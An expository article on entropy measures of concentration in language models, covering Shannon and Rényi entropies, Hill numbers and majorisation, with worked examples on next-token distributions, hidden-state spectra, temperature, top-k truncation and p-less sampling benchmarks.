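# Entropy measures of concentration in neural network representations and outputs

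## Background: predictions, internal vectors and entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a total is spread over a set of alternatives. It is low when one alternative holds nearly everything and high when all hold equal shares. The idea comes from physics and information theory. Neural network researchers apply it to a language model's output, which is a list of probabilities for what comes next in a text, and to the vectors the network computes to produce that output. A model can put nearly all its probability on one word, and the vectors in one of its layers can nearly all lie along a single line. The same formula measures both forms of concentration.

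### From text to a next-token distribution

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text, usually words or parts of words. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives a typical vocabulary size of about 50,000. For any stretch of text, the model computes a real number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

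Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a function named softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit u_i and divides by the sum of the results:

p_i = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through an example with only four tokens. The text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the candidates are "all", "the", "your" and "that", with logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to about 7.49. Dividing each by that sum gives the next-token distribution, with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

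Since e to any power is positive, softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. In a real vocabulary, tens of thousands of tokens share the probability left over from the leading candidates. These tokens form the tail of the distribution.

A user can sharpen or flatten the distribution by setting the temperature, τ. The program divides every logit by τ before applying softmax, so a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and favours the most likely tokens, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps. In the four-token case, Jurafsky and Martin show the probability of "all" rising from 0.44 at τ = 1 to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1, while at τ = 100 all four tokens have a probability of 0.25. Their figures for "your" and "that" at τ = 0.1 round to zero, but both probabilities are still positive. The probability of "that" is about 4 in 100 million, about two million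 times smaller than at τ = 1.

### Hidden states and their spectrum

Most current language models are transformers, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes component by component. A transformer starts with a vector for each input token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feedforward block, which works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector already at each position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a final matrix to produce logits.

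At each position, a transformer keeps a running total of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A hidden state is the vector that the network holds for one token at one layer.

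N hidden states from one layer form the rows of a matrix Z, which has one column for each of the D dimensions of the residual stream. Each row can represent one token of a single prompt, or a whole input as the average of its token vectors. A prompt of 100 tokens in a model with 768 dimensions gives 76,800 numbers per layer, and the question is how many directions those 100 vectors effectively span.

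Looking at the columns one by one can mislead. Suppose that there are four tokens and two dimensions, with hidden states (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3). Each column has a variance of 5, so the spread looks perfectly even. Yet the points lie mostly along the diagonal on which both coordinates are equal. The covariance matrix captures this. To build it, one subtracts each column's mean from that column, then computes ZᵀZ/N. The diagonal of the result holds the variance of each column, and the other entries show how far pairs of columns vary together. In this case it is

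[ 5  3 ]
[ 3  5 ]

The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. Here the eigenvalues are 8 along the diagonal and 2 perpendicular to it.

Eigenvalues have a further advantage for transformers. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, which means that rotating it, together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior. Such a rotation changes the column variances but not the eigenvalues.

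These eigenvalues are variances, so none is negative. Dividing each by their sum gives shares that add up to 1, in this case 0.8 and 0.2. The entropy formula requires only non-negative numbers that sum to 1, so it applies to these shares even though they are not the probabilities of any event. The normalised eigenvalues are the spectrum of the hidden states.

Many papers start instead from the N × N Gram matrix ZZᵀ, which holds the dot product of every pair of hidden states. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) divides this matrix's eigenvalues by its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. ZZᵀ and ZᵀZ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, here 32 and 8, so the shares are again 0.8 and 0.2. The singular values of Z are the square roots of these eigenvalues, about 5.66 and 2.83. Dividing the singular values by their sum gives more even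 shares, 0.67 and 0.33, so it matters whether a paper normalises the eigenvalues or the singular values.

The result also depends on whether the mean is subtracted first. Adding 5 to every coordinate in the example leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, because the four points keep their positions relative to each other. But the Gram matrix of the shifted vectors has eigenvalues of 232 and 8, or shares of 0.97 and 0.03. The large eigenvalue mostly reflects the offset that all the vectors have in common, and a reader could easily mistake it for a collapse of the differences between them.

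Real networks show this kind of concentration. Elhage and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, an eigenvalue calculation like the one above, on their models' token embeddings. In the wider models, the eigenvalues fell off quickly, and the embeddings were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions.

### Shannon entropy and the effective number

Shannon entropy is the average of minus log probability over the outcomes of a distribution:

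H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

The term −log p_i is the surprisal of outcome i. It is zero for a certain outcome and grows without limit as the outcome's probability approaches zero. Entropy is the average surprisal, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Its unit depends on the base of the logarithm. Base 2 gives bits and base e gives nats, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, or about 0.69 nats.

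Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* set out three requirements for a measure of uncertainty. First, it should vary continuously with the probabilities. Second, when outcomes are equally likely, it should increase with their number. Third, when a choice is made in two stages, the total entropy should equal the entropy of the first stage plus the average entropy of the second. For example, a choice with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 can be made by tossing a coin and then, half the time, choosing again with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Calculating the entropy in stages gives 1 + ½ × 0.918 = 1.459 bits, the same as calculating it directly. Shannon proved that only this formula, up to the choice of unit, meets all three requirements, but he put little weight on the proof and expected the definition's consequences to justify it. Dropping the third requirement allows a wider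 family of measures, the Rényi entropies, which includes Shannon's.

With four equally likely outcomes, every surprisal is 2 bits, so the average is 2 bits. For a peaked distribution of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the common outcome has a surprisal of 0.044 bits and contributes 0.043 bits to the average. Each rare outcome has a surprisal of 6.64 bits and contributes 0.066 bits. The average is therefore 0.24 bits. The three rare outcomes contribute more than four fifths of it, although their combined probability is 3%.

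The exponential of the entropy, called the effective number, is easier to picture than entropy in bits or nats. It is the number of equally likely outcomes that would have the same entropy, and equals 2^H for H in bits or e^H for H in nats. The table gives it for these two distributions and for Jurafsky and Martin's four tokens at several temperatures, with entropies calculated from the unrounded probabilities.

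| Distribution | Probabilities | Bits | Nats | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.39 | 4.00 |
| Four tokens, τ = 10 | 0.27, 0.26, 0.24, 0.23 | 2.00 | 1.38 | 3.99 |
| Four tokens, τ = 1 | 0.44, 0.33, 0.15, 0.08 | 1.75 | 1.21 | 3.36 |
| Four tokens, τ = 0.5 | 0.59, 0.32, 0.07, 0.02 | 1.34 | 0.93 | 2.54 |
| Four tokens, τ = 0.1 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 1.21 |
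| Peaked | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 1.18 |

The effective number comes from Shannon's result about long sequences. If a source has an entropy of H bits per symbol, then for most purposes its sequences of N symbols can be treated as 2^(HN) equally likely ones. For example, 100 tokens drawn independently from the four-token distribution at τ = 1 can form 4^100, or 2^200, sequences, but these can be treated as about 2^175 equally likely ones, which is 3.36 choices per token instead of 4. The theorem leaves out a class of sequences whose total probability can be made as small as one likes. This is harmless when designing a telegraph line, but less so when studying the sequences left out.

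*Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats the entropy of a next-token distribution as a proxy for the number of candidate tokens that are still plausible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is 15.6 bits.

The same calculation on the spectrum of the four hidden states, 0.8 and 0.2, gives 0.72 bits and an effective number of 1.65, so the vectors effectively use about 1.65 of their two dimensions. The Gram matrix of the shifted vectors, computed without subtracting the mean, gives 0.21 bits and an effective number of 1.16. The number of non-zero eigenvalues cannot exceed the smaller of N and D, so 100 hidden states have an effective number of at most 100, even in a model with thousands of dimensions.

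### Shape without content

Entropy depends only on the list of probabilities, not on which outcome has which probability. Swapping the values of "all" and "that" in the four-token example leaves the entropy at 1.75 bits. Ali and colleagues count this as an advantage because tokens have no natural order. Many standard summaries of a distribution, such as its moments, are therefore unstable or ill-defined for a vocabulary, but entropy reduces the whole list to one number without needing an order.

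Entropy does not show which outcomes are likely, or whether they are right or harmful. Suppose a model answers a question about a drug and puts 0.97 on one token, with 0.01 on each of three others. The entropy is 0.24 bits whether the first token begins the correct dose or a fatal one. Shannon left meaning out on purpose, as "irrelevant to the engineering problem" of sending a message accurately. Similarly, the eigenvalues in the spectrum show how unevenly the variance is divided, but not what any direction encodes or whether later layers use it.

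A single number only partly determines the shape of a distribution. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 also have an entropy of 1.75 bits, but their largest value is 0.50, compared with 0.44 in the four-token prediction, and their smallest is 0.125, compared with 0.08. Anyone who relies on such a measure therefore needs to know how much common and rare outcomes each affect the result.

The entropy of a single next-token distribution can be computed exactly, because the network supplies every probability. The entropy over whole answers has to be estimated from a sample, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different answers of 20 tokens and an experimenter sees perhaps a few hundred. The entropy of hidden states is also estimated from a limited sample of text.

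Entropy can reflect the combined weight of many improbable tokens in the tail of a distribution, but a single improbable output barely changes it. Jurafsky and Martin note that odd tokens, though individually improbable, together make up enough of the distribution that plain sampling picks them fairly often and produces weird sentences. If 40,000 tokens each have a probability of one in a million, they hold 4% of the total probability and contribute about 0.8 bits of entropy. A single harmful reply with the same probability contributes 0.00002 bits.

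## The Rényi family and how its order weighs rare and common outcomes

The Rényi entropies, the family to which Shannon entropy belongs, have an adjustable parameter, the order α, which sets how much rare outcomes count relative to common ones. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi (1961), in *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, defined the entropy of order α as

H_α = (1 / (1 − α)) · log Σ_i p_i^α

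The Rényi entropy of order α is the logarithm of the sum of the probabilities, each raised to the power α, divided by 1 − α. The division puts all orders on the same scale. With n equally likely outcomes, the sum is n^(1−α), so the entropy is log n for every α.

### Orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity

At order 0, every positive probability becomes 1, so the sum counts the possible outcomes and the entropy is the logarithm of their number. A raw next-token distribution gives every token a positive probability, so with 50,000 tokens the order-0 entropy is 15.6 bits after any text, which makes it useless there. It is informative when outcomes can be absent, as words can be from a sample of text.

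At order 1 the formula is undefined, because the probabilities sum to 1, so the logarithm is 0, and the divisor is also 0. L'Hôpital's rule gives the limit as α approaches 1 as the slope of the numerator divided by the slope of the divisor. At α = 1, the slope of log Σ p_i^α is Σ p_i log p_i, and the slope of 1 − α is −1. The limit is therefore −Σ p_i log p_i, which is Shannon entropy.

At order 2, the sum is Σ p_i², the probability that two independent draws from the distribution give the same outcome. This is called the collision probability, and its negative logarithm is the collision entropy.

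As α goes to infinity, the most likely outcome dominates the sum. In the four-token example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33, so at order 20 "the" adds less than 1/300 of what "all" adds. In the limit, the entropy becomes the min-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the largest probability.

The table gives these cases in bits for the four tokens and for the distribution 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8.

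| Order | Formula | Four tokens | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | log of the number of possible outcomes | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 (Shannon) | −Σ p_i log p_i | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 2 (collision) | −log Σ p_i² | 1.59 | 1.54 |
| ∞ (min-entropy) | −log max p_i | 1.17 | 1.00 |

The higher orders separate the two distributions because they respond to the difference in the largest probability. The Rényi entropies of one distribution over a range of orders make up its entropy profile. (Ali and colleagues use the same term for something else, the Shannon entropy at each successive layer of a network.)

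If a model's probabilities are accurate, the collision probability, Σ p_i², is also the chance that a token drawn from them is correct. *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) uses this number as a cutoff when generating text, discarding every token whose probability is below it and rescaling the rest. For the four tokens the cutoff is 0.333, so "all" is kept and "the", at 0.328, is discarded. At least one token is always kept, because the collision probability is an average of the probabilities and cannot exceed the largest of them.

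### How Rényi arrived at the formula

Rényi pointed out that additivity, a more familiar property, is much weaker than Shannon's third requirement, which concerns two-stage choices. Additivity requires only that the entropies of two independent experiments add up to the entropy of both together. Rényi entropies of every order are additive because the sum inside the logarithm for a pair of independent experiments is the product of their separate sums, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

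To single out members of this larger class, Rényi treated entropy as an average of surprisals and asked which kinds of average are compatible with additivity. The arithmetic average gives Shannon entropy. An exponential average gives the entropy of order α, which is computed by replacing each surprisal s, in bits, with 2^((1−α)s), averaging the results weighted by the outcomes' probabilities, and converting back to bits. When α is below 1, the exponent is positive and large surprisals dominate the average. When α is above 1, the exponent is negative and large surprisals contribute almost nothing. Rényi also asked the question more generally, for the information gained when one distribution replaces another, and proved that only the arithmetic and exponential averages are admissible there.

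Rényi entropies of orders other than 1 fail Shannon's third requirement. For Shannon's example of a choice with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the collision entropy is 1.36 bits when calculated directly, but 1 + ½ × 0.85 = 1.42 bits when calculated in stages. This is a reason to prefer Shannon entropy when splitting the entropy of a long answer into contributions from successive tokens.

### Why entropy never rises with the order

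The effective number of order α, the exponential of H_α, is 1 divided by an average of the probabilities. This average weights each outcome by its probability, and the order determines the type of average. It is the harmonic mean at order 0, the geometric mean at order 1, the arithmetic mean at order 2 and the maximum at infinity. In general, the average is the weighted mean of p^(α−1), raised to the power 1/(α−1).

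For example, the spectrum of the four hidden states has shares of 0.8 and 0.2. A draw from these shares gives 0.8 with probability 0.8 and 0.2 with probability 0.2. The harmonic mean is 0.50, the geometric mean 0.61, the arithmetic mean 0.68 and the maximum 0.80. The effective numbers are the reciprocals of these values, which are 2, 1.65, 1.47 and 1.25.

Averages of this type never fall as the exponent rises, since a higher exponent gives the larger values more influence. One divided by the average therefore never rises, and neither does its logarithm:

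H_0 ≥ H_1 ≥ H_2 ≥ H_∞

If all possible outcomes are equally likely, every average gives the same value and the profile is flat. A steep drop means a few outcomes dominate.

### Hill numbers

Ecologists have the same problem with species in a habitat as machine learning researchers have with tokens. Hill's *Diversity and Evenness* (1973) brought their competing indices of diversity into one continuous family, whose members estimate the effective number of species and differ only in how far they include or ignore the rarer ones. The Hill number of order α is

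D_α = (Σ_i p_i^α)^(1/(1−α))

The Hill number of order q is the exponential of the Rényi entropy of order q. The Hill numbers of orders 0, 1 and 2 are the number of species, the exponential of Shannon entropy, and 1 divided by the collision probability.

Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, argues that researchers should convert entropies to effective numbers before interpreting them. A community of sixteen equally common species is twice as diverse as one of eight, but its Shannon entropy is 4 bits compared with 3. Its Hill number is twice as large. Hill numbers also double at every order if each species splits into two equal halves, however uneven the community was. Because entropy does not double when diversity does, differences between entropies are easy to underrate. In Jost's example, a seemingly minor fall in Shannon entropy from 4.5 to 4.1 nats corresponds to a fall from 90 effective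 species to 60.

Ratios of raw indices can be misleading. Jost imagines 50 equally common bird species in Costa Rica and 50 different ones in Indonesia. The two places share no species, so each has half of the combined diversity. But dividing their average entropy by the entropy of the pooled birds gives 0.85, which suggests that the two places are similar. The same ratio is 0.99 for the Gini–Simpson index (1 minus the collision probability) and 0.5 for effective numbers at every order.

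Converting to effective numbers also makes entropies of different orders comparable. Jost describes a community with 100 species, a Shannon entropy of 3.91 nats and a Gini–Simpson index of 0.967. These convert to effective numbers of 100, 50 and 30, and the drop shows that a few species dominate. Tsallis entropy, (1 − Σ p_i^α) / (α − 1), uses the same sum as Rényi entropy but without the logarithm, and it converts to the same effective number.

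### The weight of a rare outcome

An outcome of probability ε contributes ε^α to the sum, so lower orders favour rare outcomes and higher orders favour common ones. At order 1, as Jost emphasises, outcomes count exactly in proportion to their frequency. At order ½, a one-in-a-million outcome contributes 0.001, a thousand times its probability, and an outcome with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.71, so about 700 of the rare outcomes match one common outcome. At order 2, the rare outcome contributes 10⁻¹², a millionth of its probability, and the common one contributes 0.25. Matching it would take 250 billion of the rare outcomes, but a distribution can contain at most a million.

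Two cases show how this affects the effective number. In the first, a model gives either a standard reply or a single alternative, which has a probability of one in a million. In the second, there are 40,000 such alternatives, which together have a probability of 4%.

| Order | One rare alternative | 40,000 rare alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 40,001 |
| ½ | 1.002 | 1,679 |
| 1 | 1.000015 | 1.81 |
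| 2 | 1.000002 | 1.09 |
| ∞ | 1.000001 | 1.04 |

With 40,000 alternatives, the effective number of replies ranges from tens of thousands to barely more than one, depending on the order. At order 2, the alternatives add almost nothing to the sum of squared probabilities. The effective number rises to 1.09 only because the standard reply has lost 4% of the probability.

With one alternative, only order 0 reacts strongly. It counts possible replies regardless of how often they occur, so it would give the same value of 2 if the alternative's probability were 10⁻⁶⁰. An order slightly above 0 also depends on that probability, and at order 0.1 the effective number is 1.28. But in a real vocabulary, tens of thousands of other improbable tokens would also gain weight at that order and obscure the one of interest. Lowering the order makes an entropy more sensitive to the tail as a whole, but this is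 not enough to detect one rare behaviour in it.

### Two distributions that change places

Distribution A has one outcome with probability 0.5 and 500 outcomes with probability 0.001 each. Distribution B has ten outcomes with probability 0.1 each. A could describe a model that gives a stock answer half the time and one of many rare answers otherwise, while B could describe a model that gives ten answers equally often.

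B is uniform, so its effective number is 10 at every order. For A, half of all draws yield an outcome of probability 0.5 and half yield one of probability 0.001, and the effective numbers follow from the averages of these two values:

- At order 0, A has 501 possible outcomes.
- At order 1, the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.001) = 0.0224, and 1 divided by this is 44.7.
- At order 2, the collision probability is 0.5² + 500 × 0.001² = 0.2505, and 1 divided by this is 3.99.
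- At infinity, the largest probability is 0.5, which gives 2.

| Order | A, bits | A, effective number | B, bits | B, effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.97 | 501 | 3.32 | 10 |
| 1 | 5.48 | 44.7 | 3.32 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.99 | 3.32 | 10 |
| ∞ | 1.00 | 2 | 3.32 | 10 |

A is more than four times as diverse as B when measured by Shannon entropy, but less than half as diverse when measured by collision entropy. Their profiles cross at an order of about 1.37.

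The tail of A contributes only 0.0005 of the collision probability of 0.2505, or 0.2%, so dividing the tail more finely would make almost no difference at order 2. An outcome with a probability of 0.5 alone contributes 0.25, so the effective number of order 2 cannot exceed 4, even if the other half of the probability is spread over a billion outcomes. Shannon entropy has no such limit and would keep growing as the tail was divided further. Order 2 is also easier to estimate than lower orders, which depend more on rare outcomes that a limited sample may not contain.

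Both rankings are correct because they measure different things. Recording a long series of outcomes as compactly as possible takes about 5.5 bits per outcome for A and 3.3 for B. But the next outcome is easier to guess with A, where the best guess is right half the time, than with B, where it is right a tenth of the time.

The p-less cutoff depends on the order-2 sum. For A the cutoff is 0.2505, so the program would discard all 500 rare outcomes and always produce the common one. For B the cutoff is 0.1, which all ten outcomes meet.

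### Majorisation and crossing profiles

Some pairs of distributions have the same ranking at every order. If the k largest probabilities of one distribution sum to at least as much as the k largest of the other, for every k, then the first majorises the second and is at least as concentrated at every order.

Suppose that A's 500 rare outcomes are replaced by 50, with a probability of 0.01 each. The new distribution majorises A, so its effective number is no higher than A's at any order, but the size of the drop depends on the order. The effective number falls by about 90% at order 0 (from 501 to 51), by about two thirds at order 1 (from 44.7 to 14.1), and by less than 2% at order 2 (from 3.99 to 3.92). At order infinity it remains 2.

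The orders agree because the more concentrated distribution can be turned into the less concentrated one by repeatedly moving probability from a more likely outcome to a less likely one, without moving so much that the gap between them widens. Each such move raises the entropy or leaves it unchanged. For example, moving 0.01 from an outcome at 0.5 to one at 0.1 raises the entropy at both order 2 and order ½. At order 2, the larger square falls by 0.0099 and the smaller rises by 0.0021, so the sum falls, and the entropy rises because the divisor 1 − α is negative. At order ½, the larger square root falls by 0.007 and the smaller rises by 0.015, so the sum rises, and the entropy rises with it because the divisor is positive.

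Srivastava (2026) notes in *Richness Is Not Evenness* that majorisation orders the distributions that one set of logits gives at different temperatures. Lowering the temperature of a single next-token distribution therefore lowers its Rényi entropy at every positive order, unless all its logits are equal. In the four-token example, the running totals rise from 0.44, 0.77 and 0.92 at τ = 1 to 0.59, 0.91 and 0.98 at τ = 0.5.

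Neither A nor B majorises the other, because A has the larger running total after five outcomes (0.504 against 0.5) and B has the larger one after six (0.6 against 0.505). This allows their profiles to cross.

Majorisation is sufficient for all orders to agree on a ranking, but not necessary. The running totals of (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) cross, with 0.4 against 0.5 after one outcome and 0.8 against 0.75 after two, so neither distribution majorises the other. Yet the four-outcome distribution has the higher entropy at every order. The proof uses additivity. If each distribution is combined with an independent choice between two outcomes with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the joint distribution built from the three-outcome one majorises the other, and so has the lower entropy at every order. The extra choice adds the same entropy to both sides, so the original distributions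 must have the same ranking as the joint ones.

When two profiles cross, which distribution counts as more concentrated depends on the order. Reporting only Shannon entropy therefore amounts to choosing one weighting, and a different order could reverse the conclusion. Srivastava found such reversals in language models trained repeatedly on their own text. They do not always occur. Ali and colleagues report that their layer-by-layer results hold across a range of orders that includes 1, and they use Shannon entropy as a default for that reason. Computing several orders from the same probabilities takes almost no extra computation and reveals any crossing among those orders. If the profiles cross, the ranking has to be based on the purpose of the measurement, such as whether repeated answers or lost rare ones matter more.

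## Entropy of the next-token distribution

Anyone with access to a language model's logits can compute the entropy of its next-token distribution exactly, at every order and without drawing a single token. For Shannon entropy, putting the softmax formula into the definition gives

H = log Σ_j exp(u_j) − Σ_i p_i u_i

which is the log of the softmax denominator minus the average logit. For the four tokens of the earlier example, that is log 7.49 − 0.80 = 1.21 nats. Researchers use the same formula on predictions that they decode from a network's inner layers.

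"The entropy of a model" is an average over contexts, the stretches of text that the model continues, and sampling error comes only from the choice of contexts. If entropy varies between contexts with a standard deviation of 2 bits, the average over 400 independent contexts has a standard error of 0.1 bits. Neighbouring positions in one book are not independent, so the error is larger when contexts are sampled that way. An average over novels also may not hold for computer code.

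Mean entropy and mean effective number can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model has an effective number of 1 in half its contexts and 100 in the rest, while another has 20 everywhere. The second model has the higher mean entropy (4.32 bits against 3.32) but the lower mean effective number (20 against 50.5). Srivastava repeatedly trained a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on its own text and found that its mean entropy rose by 0.75 bits while its mean effective number fell by 25 tokens.

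### When an interface returns only the top tokens

Companies that sell access to a model usually return the probabilities of only a few leading tokens. Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, give OpenAI's limit as 20 per position. Let K be the number of tokens returned and ε the total probability of all the others. Shannon's rule for two-stage choices then splits the entropy exactly, as in *AdaKP* (2026):

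H = h(ε) + (1 − ε) H_head + ε H_tail

Here h(ε) is the entropy of whether the next token is among the returned tokens, while H_head and H_tail are the entropies within the returned and hidden groups after rescaling each to sum to 1. The user can compute everything except H_tail. H_tail is 0 if one token holds all the hidden probability and log(|V| − K) if the hidden tokens share it equally, where |V| is the vocabulary size. With 50,000 tokens and K = 20, the maximum is 15.6 bits, so the user can narrow the total entropy to a range 15.6ε bits wide.

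*Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) uses the lower end of this range, counting the hidden tokens as a single outcome. Moslonka and colleagues instead sum −p log p over only the returned tokens. The table shows how much of the entropy this sum can leave out.

| Probability outside the top 20 | Missing entropy, at least | Missing entropy, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 0.3% | 0.025 bits | 0.072 bits |
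| 0.01% | 0.0013 bits | 0.0029 bits |

The upper bound was tighter in the paper's own experiments because the program sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens. At most 30 tokens could then share the hidden probability, so a hidden probability of 5% could add at most 0.46 bits to the entropy.

Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, measured 12 language models and found that the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability, depending on the model. The top token alone held 57% to 65%. Moslonka and colleagues examined 180,000 tokens generated by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and found that the median probability outside the top 10 was below 0.01%. But the median doesn't reflect the uncertain positions, where most of the missing entropy lies. Shapiro and colleagues conclude that entropy computed from the top 20 tokens closely approximates the full entropy. This is reasonable for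 a model whose top 20 tokens hold 99.7% of the probability, but at 95% as much as a full bit could be missing, compared with a total of 1.75 bits in the four-token example.

Shapiro and colleagues rescale the 20 probabilities to sum to 1 before computing the entropy. According to *AdaKP*, this kind of estimate can be too high as well as too low, for instance when the returned tokens have nearly equal probabilities and a much more likely token is left out. This seems to be a mistake, because if the interface returns the most likely tokens, that token would be among them. The rescaled list then majorises the full distribution, so its entropy can't be higher than that of the full distribution.

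Truncation affects higher-order entropies much less. No hidden token is more likely than the last one returned, so if the hidden tokens have total probability ε, they add at most ε times that token's probability to the collision probability, Σ p_i². With 20 tokens returned and 5% of the probability hidden, this is at most 0.0024. If the top token has a probability of 0.6, the collision probability is at least 0.36, and the error in the order-2 entropy is at most 0.01 bits. Min-entropy depends only on the top token's probability, so truncation does not affect it.

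Moslonka and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a widely used program for running models, typically report probabilities at temperature τ = 1, whatever temperature they use to draw tokens. An entropy computed from these probabilities describes the model before the user's settings take effect. Converting the probabilities to a higher temperature is unreliable, because hidden tokens, whose probabilities aren't reported, matter most at high temperatures. For example, if 49,980 hidden tokens share 5% of the probability equally at τ = 1, they would hold at least about 92% at τ = 2.

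### What temperature and truncation do to entropy

The previous section used majorisation to show that a lower temperature lowers the entropy at every positive order. For order 2, Srivastava gives a short direct proof. Write β for 1/τ, so that p_i is proportional to exp(βu_i), and μ for the average logit, Σ p_i u_i. As β increases, p_i changes at the rate p_i(u_i − μ): tokens with above-average logits gain probability and the others lose it. The collision probability therefore changes at the rate

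d/dβ Σ p_i² = 2 Σ p_i² (u_i − μ) = 2 Cov(p, u)

The covariance is between the probability and the logit of a token drawn from the distribution. If two tokens are drawn independently, the one with the higher logit also has the higher probability, so the difference in logits times the difference in probabilities is never negative. The average of that product is twice the covariance, so the covariance is positive unless all the logits are equal, in which case it is zero.

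Raising the temperature strictly lowers the collision probability and so strictly raises the order-2 entropy. For the four tokens, the collision probability is 0.459 at τ = 0.5, 0.333 at τ = 1 and 0.251 at τ = 10. The entropy approaches log |V| as the temperature grows. As the temperature approaches zero, the entropy falls to log m, where m is the number of tokens tied for the highest logit. If there is no tie, this limit is 0.

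Truncation works in the other direction. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale what is left. If the retained set S has total probability a, the new collision probability is

Σ_{i∈S} (p_i / a)² = (1/a) × (average p_i over draws that land in S)

Token probability averaged over draws that land among the most likely tokens is at least as large as the average over all draws, which is the collision probability before truncation. Dividing by a, the total probability of the kept tokens, makes the result strictly larger because a is less than 1, so the order-2 entropy falls. In Srivastava's example of 100 equally likely tokens, keeping 20 raises the collision probability from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowers the entropy by 2.3 bits, from 6.64 to 4.32.

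The proof works only if S contains the most likely tokens. For the distribution 0.9, 0.05, 0.05, discarding the most likely token and renormalizing raises the order-2 entropy from 0.295 bits to 1 bit.

Top-k sampling keeps k tokens, so the entropy cannot exceed log k at any temperature. With k = 20, the maximum is 4.32 bits. Under top-p sampling, the limit can rise with temperature, because programs usually apply the temperature first and a flatter distribution needs more tokens to reach the threshold. With p = 0.9, top-p keeps two of the four example tokens at τ = 0.5, three at τ = 1 and all four at τ = 10. In a vocabulary of 50,000, raising the temperature can let in thousands of unsuitable tokens.

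### Tests of p-less sampling

p-less sampling, which discards every token whose probability is below the collision probability, is a response to this problem. Tan and colleagues compute the cutoff after applying the temperature, so it falls as the distribution flattens, but the number of tokens kept stays under control. Each kept token has at least the cutoff probability and together they have at most 1, so there can be no more of them than the effective number of order 2. The rule is also strict. Whenever one token has a probability above 0.62, its square alone exceeds everything left for the others, and p-less keeps only that token.

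Tan and colleagues compared p-less with five other methods at temperatures from 0.5 to 2. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for p-less, top-p with p = 0.9, and min-p, set here to keep tokens at least a tenth as likely as the most likely token.

| Model | τ | p-less | min-p | top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 26.9 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
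| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 25.3 | 24.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 57.5 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 53.7 | 45.7 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1 | 93.3 | 92.4 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 92.8 | 91.7 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2 | 89.2 | 86.1 | 0.2 |

At temperature τ = 2, top-p's arithmetic accuracy falls sharply, while p-less's barely changes. At τ = 1, the three methods are within 2.5 points of each other. The figures for Mistral and Llama-3 come from a single random seed, so differences of about a point mean little. A user who wants correct arithmetic can use almost any of these methods at a temperature of 1 or below.

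p-less seems to hold up at high temperatures largely because it cancels much of their effect. On QASC, a set of science questions, a measure of how little the text repeats itself stayed between 0.63 and 0.64 for p-less at every temperature tested, while for top-p it rose from 0.63 to 1.00. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, gave Mistral-7B 57.6% on GSM8K, practically the same as p-less at τ = 1. Beam search, a slower method that follows several candidate texts at once, reached 61.6%.

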